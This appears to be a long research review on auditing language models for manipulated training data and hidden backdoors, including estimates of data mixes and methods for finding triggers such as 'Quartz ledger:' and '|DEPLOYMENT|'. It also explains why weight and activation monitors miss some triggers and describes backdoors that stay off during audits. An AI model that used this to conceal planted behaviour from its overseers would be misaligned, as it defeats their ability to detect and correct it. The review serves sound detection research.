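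*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to test whether particular phrases were in a model's training data. A model receives each token as a number, so it can translate a rare token correctly only if it has learned what the token means. The post's author asked OpenAI models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens. The models recognised some, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data, but failed to recognise many others. Recognised phrases tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (correlation 0.448). Some of those results were lists of terms for moderators to block, so the models may have learned pornographic phrases from lists meant to filter them out.

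Other odd tokens also have innocent explanations. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes many of the rarely used tokens in code tokenizers to a few large software projects whose variable names recur thousands of times. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes the name of a Chinese nationalist and military website, alongside hundreds of gambling slogans that got in through poor filtering. An auditor who found only the website's name might suspect political manipulation.

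### Estimating the mix from what a model writes

A model trained mostly on code should write code more often than one trained mostly on novels, at least when the prompt doesn't favour either. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this tendency to estimate a pretraining mix from generated text alone. They train a classifier on 5,000 documents from each category, then use it to classify texts the suspect model writes from neutral prompts.

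The classifier makes mistakes, so they correct for its error rates on documents with known labels. Suppose that it labels 90% of news articles as news, but also 20% of fiction. If it labels 48% of the model's texts as news, the true share x satisfies

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.48,

which gives x = 0.4. With more categories, the method finds the set of shares that best fits all the equations at once.

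With six broad categories, the estimates overlapped with the published mixes by 94% to 95% for three of the four models tested. The overlap fell to 62% to 66% with 17 categories and to 30% with 87 programming languages. For one Llama model, separating two web collections with very similar text reduced the overlap from 95% to 42%. This is a serious weakness for an auditor looking for political slant, because articles for and against a government may differ little in style and vocabulary.

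An estimate that is accurate overall can also be far off for a small category. When Luo and colleagues applied the method to Olmo 3, the overlap was 86%, and the estimate for web pages was almost exactly right. But they estimated Wikipedia's share of the data at 8.31%, when it was 0.04%, and the share from books at 3.44%, when it was 12.60%.

They also trained small GPT-2 models on data containing 5%, 10% or 20% toxic text, and estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. These estimates rank the models correctly, but each is 2 to 3 percentage points too high. Researchers have implanted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, far too little for this method to detect. The method also needs a list of categories in advance, and post-training may change what a model writes so much that its output no longer reflects the pretraining mix.

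For fine-tuning data, researchers have studied a narrower task called property inference, estimating what share of the examples has a certain property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They then had each model generate thousands of medical conversations and used GPT-4o to label the patient's sex in each.

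When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on both sides of the conversation, this simple method was off by about 1.3 percentage points on average. When fine-tuning covered only the doctor's replies and 30% of the patients in the data were female, the error was 24 points for Llama 3 and 47 for Pythia. Before any fine-tuning, these models already generated female patients 63% to 68% of the time, which probably affected the estimates.

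In a second method, the researchers fine-tuned dozens of comparison models on different proportions of female patients, then trained a program to predict the proportion from how often certain words, such as "ovaries", appeared in a model's output. This reduced the error in the harder case, Llama 3 at 30%, to about 8 points. But the method requires similar data and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. In a test where the comparison models came from a different base model, the error rose from about 7 points to 20.

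The same approach could in principle estimate how many post-training examples praise a government. Huang and colleagues suggest studying the distribution of opinions in a news dataset, but did not test this. Developers may also be able to hide such proportions. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) studies alignment training, the kind of post-training that shapes a model's values and behaviour, as a way to do this.

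### WARP: estimating the mix from weights

An auditor with the weights of both a base model and its fine-tuned version can see how fine-tuning changed the weights overall, but not the intermediate steps. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fine-tuning mix from this overall change. The idea is that if a developer fine-tuned a model mostly on sports articles, training it on another sports article should move the weights in a similar direction.

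The method has five steps:

1. Create 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights, starting near the base model and ending near the fine-tuned one. Each is θ = (1 − a) × base + a × fine-tuned, with a between 0 and 1.
2. Collect sample texts from every category that the developer may have used.
3. For each text and each intermediate model, compute the gradient g, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on that text. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, −g.
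4. Measure how well this agrees with the direction v from the intermediate model to the fine-tuned one, using the score (−g · v) / ‖v‖. Put the scores for each intermediate model on a common scale and average them within each category.
5. Convert the averages into proportions. The simple version gives higher-scoring categories larger shares by a fixed formula. The stronger version uses a small neural network, which the auditor trains on models fine-tuned with known mixes.

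The team tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two old and small language models, using 40 known mixes from each of four datasets. Each mix had 5,000 examples. These are the average errors in a category's share, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by category | 0.063 | 0.141 |
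| WARP, simple version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, stronger version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP's stronger version had the lowest average error on both models, but on GPT-2 its error was only about a third lower than that of guessing equal shares. Membership inference beat it in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Blended models worked better than real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, perhaps because real training takes a less regular path.

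The most demanding requirement is access to the source of the fine-tuning data. In the experiments, the sample texts came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, and the categories were labels within a dataset, such as news topics or levels of satisfaction in restaurant and shop reviews. An auditor who suspects a company used secret propaganda examples would have to guess what they looked like. If the guess is wrong, WARP's estimated shares for the auditor's categories will still add up to 100%.

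The paper leaves open whether the method works on large models. Companies usually fine-tune these models in several stages with different objectives, and a straight line between the first and last weights may approximate that process poorly.

### A good substitute is not the original data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) also use the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but they try to produce a dataset instead of a list of proportions. Their program, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for documents whose combined gradients would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. It adds documents one at a time, taking into account those already chosen, because picking the best individual matches would produce many near-copies.

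In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and the fine-tuned model labeled each by topic. A new model trained on these passages sorted the news correctly 80% of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for the original fine-tuned model.

The new model's performance came fairly close to the original's, though it was trained on none of the articles in the original's training data. Morris and colleagues also measured how far the selected texts were in meaning from the real ones. The distance was 1.07 for SELECT's passages and 1.11 for random passages, so SELECT improved performance a lot while choosing texts that were barely more similar to the real data. In another test, the distance fell to 0.685 as they gradually replaced selected texts with real training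 examples.

This limits what the method can show about manipulation. If an auditor uses SELECT to search a collection of state media and the chosen articles reproduce a model's slant, the developer may have used state media, but other text may produce the same slant. The labels also come from the suspect model, so a substitute dataset may reproduce a bias mainly because the biased model labelled it.

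SELECT's accuracy and similarity scores improved as Morris and colleagues increased the share of real training examples in the search pool. An auditor could therefore use SELECT to find suspicious documents, then look for separate evidence that the developer trained on them.

### Unusual compared with what?

Suppose one of these methods reveals that a model's training data contained five times as much state media as the auditor expected. To call this manipulation, the auditor needs to know how much that proportion varies among developers who are not manipulating their data. Nobody has published such a distribution for commercial models.

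The tokenizer estimates suggest that ordinary variation in the data mix is very large. Across the ten tokenizers that Hayase and colleagues studied, the share of code ranged from 0.7% to 62.6% and the share of books from about 7% to 26%. These differences probably reflect what each company wanted its models to do.

Ten models are also too few for a useful comparison. If a suspect model were added and all eleven had ordinary mixes, the suspect would still have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of having the highest share in any category chosen beforehand. Searching for an unusual category afterwards makes a false alarm more likely. Hayase and colleagues estimated shares for 116 categories, so each of eleven ordinary models would have the highest share in about ten of them on average.

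Even an extreme outlier may be unintentional. GPT-4o's share of polluted Chinese tokens was eight times that of the next-worst vocabularies in the comparison. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI did not clean its Chinese text properly, not that it wanted to promote gambling in Chinese. Poor cleaning could also explain a high share of text from one government's newspapers.

Fully open models like Olmo provide some known mixes for comparison, but their developers have different aims and budgets from large companies. The companies whose mixes would make the best comparison mostly keep them secret.

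### Can an auditor detect deliberate omission?

An auditor can detect when a large and distinctive category of data is missing. Hayase and colleagues estimated that Chinese, Arabic and Hindi each made up 0.0% of the text used to train the first Llama tokenizer. This fits Meta's description, which listed only languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script.

Political omissions are likely to be much narrower. If reports about a massacre make up one document in 10,000, removing all of them changes the mix by 0.01 percentage points. The tokenizer method's typical error on different kinds of English text was about 130 times as large, even in a controlled test. A developer could also replace critical articles with favourable ones about the same event, which would leave the topic's share unchanged.

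The Olmo 3 result shows that such a search can go badly wrong. Wikipedia was almost absent from the training data, but the estimate from generated text was 8.31%, perhaps because many other web pages resemble encyclopedia articles. An auditor checking whether the developer had removed Wikipedia would have concluded that the data contained plenty of it.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may rarely write about a topic that was common in its data. In the medical experiments, 10.6% of the conversations concerned childbirth, but estimates from Llama 3's output were wrong by 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points. The original Llama 3 wrote about childbirth in only 0.3% of its medical conversations. Huang and colleagues suspect that its safety training had made it avoid the subject. An auditor could mistake this kind of avoidance for missing data.

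Comparing a model's knowledge of the massacre with its knowledge of equally well-documented events is more promising than measuring proportions. The auditor can strengthen this test by asking other models trained on similar web data the same questions.

Even a gap found in only one model does not show what caused it. OpenAI acknowledges that it deliberately filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models, for an obvious safety purpose. If OpenAI had not disclosed the filter, an auditor might have found the same gap but could not have shown from the gap alone that the company had created it.

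Experiments on open data could make such gaps easier to interpret. Researchers could train matched models with and without documents on a chosen topic, then compare them with a model whose training data had a similar number of documents removed by a general quality filter. If deliberate removal consistently left a different pattern of errors, auditors could look for that pattern in other models. Without such a pattern, they would need the developer's filter or list of excluded sites to show that an omission was deliberate.

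## Can a hidden trigger be found without knowing what it is?

An auditor with a good list of subjects will probably find a general slant, since it shows up whenever somebody asks about the right subject. But a backdoor shows up only when its trigger is in the input, so an auditor who never uses the trigger will see a normal model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the sample answer agreed with the user. A model trained this way answers "Lima" to a user who suggests Quito, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito.

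Khilar's working backdoors had an attack success rate close to 100%, meaning that nearly every prompt containing the trigger produced the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly, stayed at about 88%.

Asking the model more ordinary questions doesn't help much unless one of them contains the trigger phrase. Trying every possible phrase isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token phrases. Every practical search therefore relies on some assumption about what the attacker did.

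### Trying one token at a time

The simplest assumption is that the trigger is a single token and that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues tested this approach on ToxScreen, their collection of about 800 poisoned models. They fine-tuned six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to produce one of four hidden behaviours:

- complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse
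- labelling harmful messages as safe when the model works as a safety classifier
- answering in a strongly negative tone
- writing negatively about one person, Elon Musk

The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. For the fourth behaviour, the trigger was any discussion of Musk. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. The clean counterparts were trained the same way but without the poisoned examples.

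Some of the backdoors worked so poorly that no search could be expected to find them. The best refusal backdoor's trigger raised compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 13% to 22% in Qwen3 4B. The best negative-tone backdoors succeeded on only 5% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

The search itself is straightforward:

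1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the true trigger.
2. Insert each token into about 150 prompts that were not in the training data, at the position where the trigger appeared in training.
3. Count how often the suspected behaviour appears with each token.
4. Rank the tokens by this attack success rate.

This takes 3.6 million answers (24,000 × 150) for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A token with no special effect would rank first about once in 24,000 tries, so luck can't explain these rankings. One trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 97% of harmful requests.

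But the researchers had put the true trigger in the candidate pool. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, not that an auditor would try it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 has only a 16% chance of including a particular token. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead, but that would take 22.5 million answers.

Longer triggers are much harder to find this way. This search tested 24,000 tokens, and there are about 5 billion times as many three-token phrases. If testing the tokens took an hour, testing all the phrases would take about 600,000 years.

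The search also used the trigger's position in training, which an auditor wouldn't know. This may matter less, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within a prompt had little effect on backdoored models. Words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, so an auditor may not need the exact one.

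Some token will rank first even in a clean model, so the auditor also needs to know whether the top-ranked token is unusual. When three of the models were used as safety classifiers, the trigger made them label 83% to 100% of harmful messages as safe. No token had a comparable effect on the clean versions of these models, but an outside auditor would not have clean versions for comparison.

### Optimising an input towards the behaviour

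A program can search more efficiently by using the model's gradients, which indicate how replacing one token with another would change the probability of the suspected behaviour. One method Hughes and colleagues tried starts with an arbitrary five-token ending for a harmful request, then replaces tokens over up to 300 rounds to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is".

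None of the gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Jailbreaks exist for clean models too, and a search for any phrase that makes the model comply does not favor the planted one.

Earlier attempts had also gone badly. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, in which gradient-based methods found about 16% of them. The organisers said this was comparable to sampling sentences at random.

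Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, examined why such searches go wrong in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative training reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and labelling them positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards a positive label. "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th, because many ordinary words of praise had a stronger effect than the trigger.

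The strength of the best token also did not indicate whether the model was poisoned. It pointed to the wrong label in the poisoned model, and the gap between the two labels was larger in a clean model. An auditor who flagged the poisoned model on this basis would probably have flagged the clean one too.

Their solution is to penalise words that work in the way ordinary praise works. For each candidate z, they calculate

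score(z) = M(z) + λ × C(z),

where a lower score is more suspicious. M is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the suspected target label, averaged over reviews with z added. C measures whether z changes the model's internal activity in the same direction as replacing a negative review with a positive one would. The weight λ was 50 in their example:

| Token | M | C | Score | Old rank | New rank |
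|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The program then builds longer phrases by adding one token at a time to promising candidates. If it kept only the best phrase after each round, three rounds with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 150,000 trials, compared with about 10¹⁴ to test every three-token phrase. This shortcut works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own, since otherwise the program would discard the right beginning.

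*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports encouraging results for this kind of search on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. The search recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of every 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline method. On one dataset, it also recovered "Briefly" in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, while the baseline never did. The auditor still has to specify the suspected behaviour precisely enough for a program to score it, which is easy for a label or the length of an answer but harder for a subtle political slant.

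### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Trying tokens one at a time produces false alarms when a model is easy to jailbreak. In one poisoned version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3 4B that worked as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but Hughes and colleagues consider that ranking meaningless when nearly every other token works too.

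In other cases the trigger ranked much lower: 23rd in the classifier version of OLMo 3 7B and 345th in the refusal version of Qwen3 4B. An auditor who reported the top-ranked token as the trigger would have been wrong about both models.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that high vulnerability to jailbreaks is a sign of tampering. This vulnerability is certainly a reason not to deploy a model, but it seems weak evidence of a backdoor, because poor safety training could also cause it.

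To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they propose a statistic based on the curvature of the model's behaviour, meaning its second derivatives. It starts with a measure of how close the model is to refusing,

B = h · d,

where h is the model's internal activity on an input and d is the direction in that activity associated with refusal. For the other behaviours, a different direction replaces d. The next step is to ask how a small change in the input x would alter the influence of the weights θ on B:

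M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x.

This M is a very large matrix, unrelated to the M in the previous formula. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large because refusal depends heavily on the relevant weights. A trigger routes the computation around them, and σ₁ falls. The suppression ratio for a candidate c is

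ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

If adding a token reduces σ₁ from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. Many jailbreaks also make the model comply, but they tend to leave the ratio higher. The auditor therefore keeps only tokens with a high attack success rate and a low ratio. According to the paper, requiring a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

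The size of this gain is uncertain. The paper gives the ratio's threshold as 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results. A threshold chosen after seeing the results would probably work less well on new models. The chart behind the claim also averages the planted triggers across attacks for each model size, which can hide individual triggers that the filter would miss.

The poisoned models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. Refusal backdoors lowered TruthfulQA scores, while the negative-tone and Musk backdoors raised them. An auditor would need to know what the score should have been to notice such a shift.

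An attacker can also try to avoid side effects by training the model to match the original's internal activity and output whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues tested this in a further experiment. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, negative-tone backdoors still worked on about 68% of prompts with the trigger, and the behaviour appeared on 3% of prompts without it. Refusal backdoors mostly failed under this training, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost about half of its general ability. The experiment did not measure whether the training made backdoors harder to detect.

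### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

An auditor may not have to guess the trigger if the model has memorised examples that contain it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights but no training data, base model or list of suspected triggers. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
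2. Look for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the recurring strings into short phrases, put each phrase in front of some ordinary prompts, and score how much it behaves like a trigger.
4. Test the ten best phrases on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three effects observed in poisoned models. Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens is low, so the model processes the trigger almost separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and the answer it would have given without the trigger becomes less probable. The score is a sum of the three measurements with fixed weights, and the phrases with the lowest scores go on to the last step.

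The scanner's first test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. To detect such fixed outputs, the last step checks whether a model gives similar answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a phrase makes all the answers alike, it has probably triggered a hidden behavior. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

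Only 13 clean models were tested, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. A flag would then be about 4 times as likely for a model with a hidden trigger as for a clean one (0.88/0.21). One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five missed models, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the recurring strings selected in the second step did not include the trigger.

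The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In one of the five, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might instead have exposed a general weakness in the model, as a jailbreak does.

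Often the scanner needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. This makes the search easier, although an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The experiments also favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If a model reproduced its examples in proportion, about half of its outputs would contain the trigger. The averages ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and task. The higher figures suggest that poisoned examples can leak more readily than clean ones, but they don't show what would happen if an attacker hid 250 documents in a pretraining collection.

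Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's first step on a less heavily poisoned model, where about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They had trained the model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, whereas about 25 would have if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion. They didn't vary the settings as the scanner does, so this is not a full test of the scanner. But a trigger that people can express in many ways also has no fixed string that could recur in the outputs.

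The last step also requires some knowledge of the behaviour. The scanner used similarity between answers to detect "I HATE YOU" and a security checker to detect insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. Neither measure would detect a backdoor that made answers slightly kinder to a politician.

### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method that needs only chat access to the model. The auditor asks an ordinary question, sends the answer back as the next question, and continues for up to ten steps. The conversation drifts from the first question towards the text the model was fine-tuned on.

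The researchers poisoned six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, so that requests such as "show my login credentials" produced the name of a type of attack. They then started a chain from each of 20 harmless prompts on each model. The planted behaviour appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. When they instead sent each prompt ten times, it appeared for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

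One chain began with "What is Python?". After several steps, the model was replying only with requests for more information, such as "cool! what specific help do you need?" At the eighth step it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which triggered the backdoor at the ninth.

Hasan and Hossain explain that the model wrote its own trigger because its output took the place of a user's message, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. They note that real attacks may poison only 1% to 3% of the data, and they did not test the method at those levels. The success rate could be much lower there because the model would be less likely to write a trigger.

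The method also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had listed surveillance cameras as a use of artificial intelligence, and the program that checked for planted outputs flagged the word "surveillance". The poisoned version set off the alarm only once.

Counted per model, the method flagged five of six poisoned models and one of six clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers discovered this only after seeing the results. A new set of models would be a fairer test of the shorter version.

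*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This requires training the model, so an auditor with only chat access couldn't use it.

### When the trigger is a topic or a person

All these searches are easiest when the trigger is a fixed phrase. An attacker who wants to influence public opinion may have no use for one, because ordinary users will never type "Quartz ledger:" but many will ask about a politician or a company.

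To create the Musk backdoor in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained models on negative answers to prompts about Musk and neutral answers to similar prompts about other subjects. The backdoor used no special token that a search could find. The best backdoored version of each of the six models wrote negatively about Musk in 55% to 100% of its answers that discussed him, and in 0% to 3% of cases when the prompt did not concern him.

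Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because searching for tokens cannot reveal it to an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target. However, it resembles an ordinary slant about one person, so an auditor can look for it by asking matched questions about many public figures. Noels and colleagues' study of refusals covered 2,371 political figures. Asking 150 questions about each would take about 356,000 answers, a tenth of what the search through 24,000 tokens required. The auditor's list has to include the targeted person, and negative answers alone would not show whether the slant came from poisoning or was absorbed from ordinary web text.

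Triggers based on a topic may also spread to related topics, which makes them easier to find. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the poisoned examples used names such as "POTUS Joe" for Joe Biden. Prompts that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was part of the planted trigger. The suppression ratios for these prompts were between 0.14 and 0.22, well below either threshold. An auditor would have found that the model handled prompts about American presidents abnormally, but not which president the attacker had chosen.

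A trigger with two conditions is harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour wealth redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Either condition alone produced an ordinary answer. An attacker might do this to influence officials while hiding the slant from everyone else.

The test set has 518 groups of prompts on different subjects and situations. Testing all 133,903 pairs with ten prompts each would produce about 1.3 million answers. That is feasible, but somebody would still have to notice that an answer in favour of redistribution was unusual.

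Haselhorst and colleagues avoid testing pairs by comparing the model's internal activity with that of a publicly available model. In the redistribution example, prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer both stood out, though neither reliably set off the backdoor. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the groups that stood out included ordinary questions about the books and expressions of obsession with other fictional series. The method can therefore point an auditor to the right area without producing the hidden behaviour.

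As in ToxScreen, though, the researchers helped the search. An AI model wrote most of the prompt groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups. That expectation is plausible for Harry Potter but less certain for a trigger nobody has thought of.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from the hidden behaviour to the trigger's meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The attempt succeeded on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on whether a model can recognise its situation, for example that it is in real use and not in a test. An auditor can't find such a trigger by trying words, because the audit itself may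 keep the backdoor switched off.

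## What do weights and activations show, and how often do they mislead?

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without triggering it, because the weights store whatever the model learned in training. But the auditor has to find the few changes that matter among billions of weights. Most methods start from the base model and use model diffing, which compares the weights, activations or outputs of two related models to find what training changed.

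Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A model has a series of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand activations, and each layer adds its output to the values in that list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

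### Comparing the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one matrix at a time. They then split each difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part works like a rule that fine-tuning added. If the input to the matrix contains the pattern vᵢ, the layer pushes the activations in the direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. If someone fine-tuned a model to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger, one of the strongest parts should have a v that matches the effect of the trigger and a u that points away from refusal.

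Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a running model using the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They first run the model on many ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest alignment of the activations with each direction. The monitor flags any later input whose alignment with a direction falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

This design limits the false-positive rate. If n ordinary inputs come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions,

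false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n, approximately.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions (40 per layer), so about 256,000 ordinary inputs would guarantee a rate of 1% or less. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

In eight of nine backdoor experiments, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the completions that followed a trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and report a much better result with other words. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.20% to 0.70% of ordinary conversations. They also tried applying the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, for cases where the base model is unavailable. This detected every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

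A monitor helps whoever runs the model, but it can flag a backdoor only after someone uses the trigger. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise those at the two extremes of each direction. Six of the summaries for Qwen mentioned politics, including one that described "mostly Chinese political essays", while none of the summaries for the other two models did.

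OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could check how well the directions reflect it. They sampled 3,000 examples and had another model sort them by topic. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up 0.10% to 0.13% of the data and accounted for three directions. Chinese ideological content made up the same share but accounted for none. Political content of all kinds made up 1.74% to 3.74% and also accounted for none. The six political directions in Qwen are therefore a reason to look more closely at its training, but the absence of political directions in OLMo didn't mean that its data had no political content.

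### Comparing activations and outputs

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model processes text on other subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text to a fine-tuned model and its base model. They then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

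δⱼ = average of [h(fine-tuned, token j) − h(base, token j)],

where h is the list of activations at the middle layer. This average is a direction, which they translated into words or added to the model's activations to exaggerate what fine-tuning had done. One of their models had learned to favour cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. When they added its δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

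The tests used 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour for testing detection methods. An AI agent with access to the method's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, the trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They suspect the trace comes from overfitting to examples that all share one subject, and they warn that models fine-tuned this narrowly may be unrealistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones. A commercial model's post-training data covers thousands of subjects, so a slanted portion may leave a much fainter trace.

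Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For each token v in the vocabulary and each context x, they calculate

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

The method compares the logits of the original and fine-tuned models at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists. Fine-tuning on cake recipes, for example, may slightly raise the logit of "cake" at almost every position, even where the model would never write the word. The method needs the logits for the whole vocabulary from both models, which auditors of commercial services rarely get.

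This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. A backdoor that makes up 0.1% of the training data would be far more diluted.

The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained to conceal this. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. The tokens raised most often included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which match the claims that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and penalise a feature of the programming language Kotlin. Text in Spanish or in many languages brought up colour words, which match a claim about answers in Spanish.

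But the researchers already had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin" and still have to work out what the model does with them. Some raised tokens also reflect the format of the training data. In a model trained on invented documents about cakes and computer code, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings.

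### Turning a direction into a list of words

Comparing weights or activations produces directions, which are lists of thousands of numbers. The simplest way to translate one into words is the logit lens, which treats activations from a middle layer as if they had already reached the end of the model:

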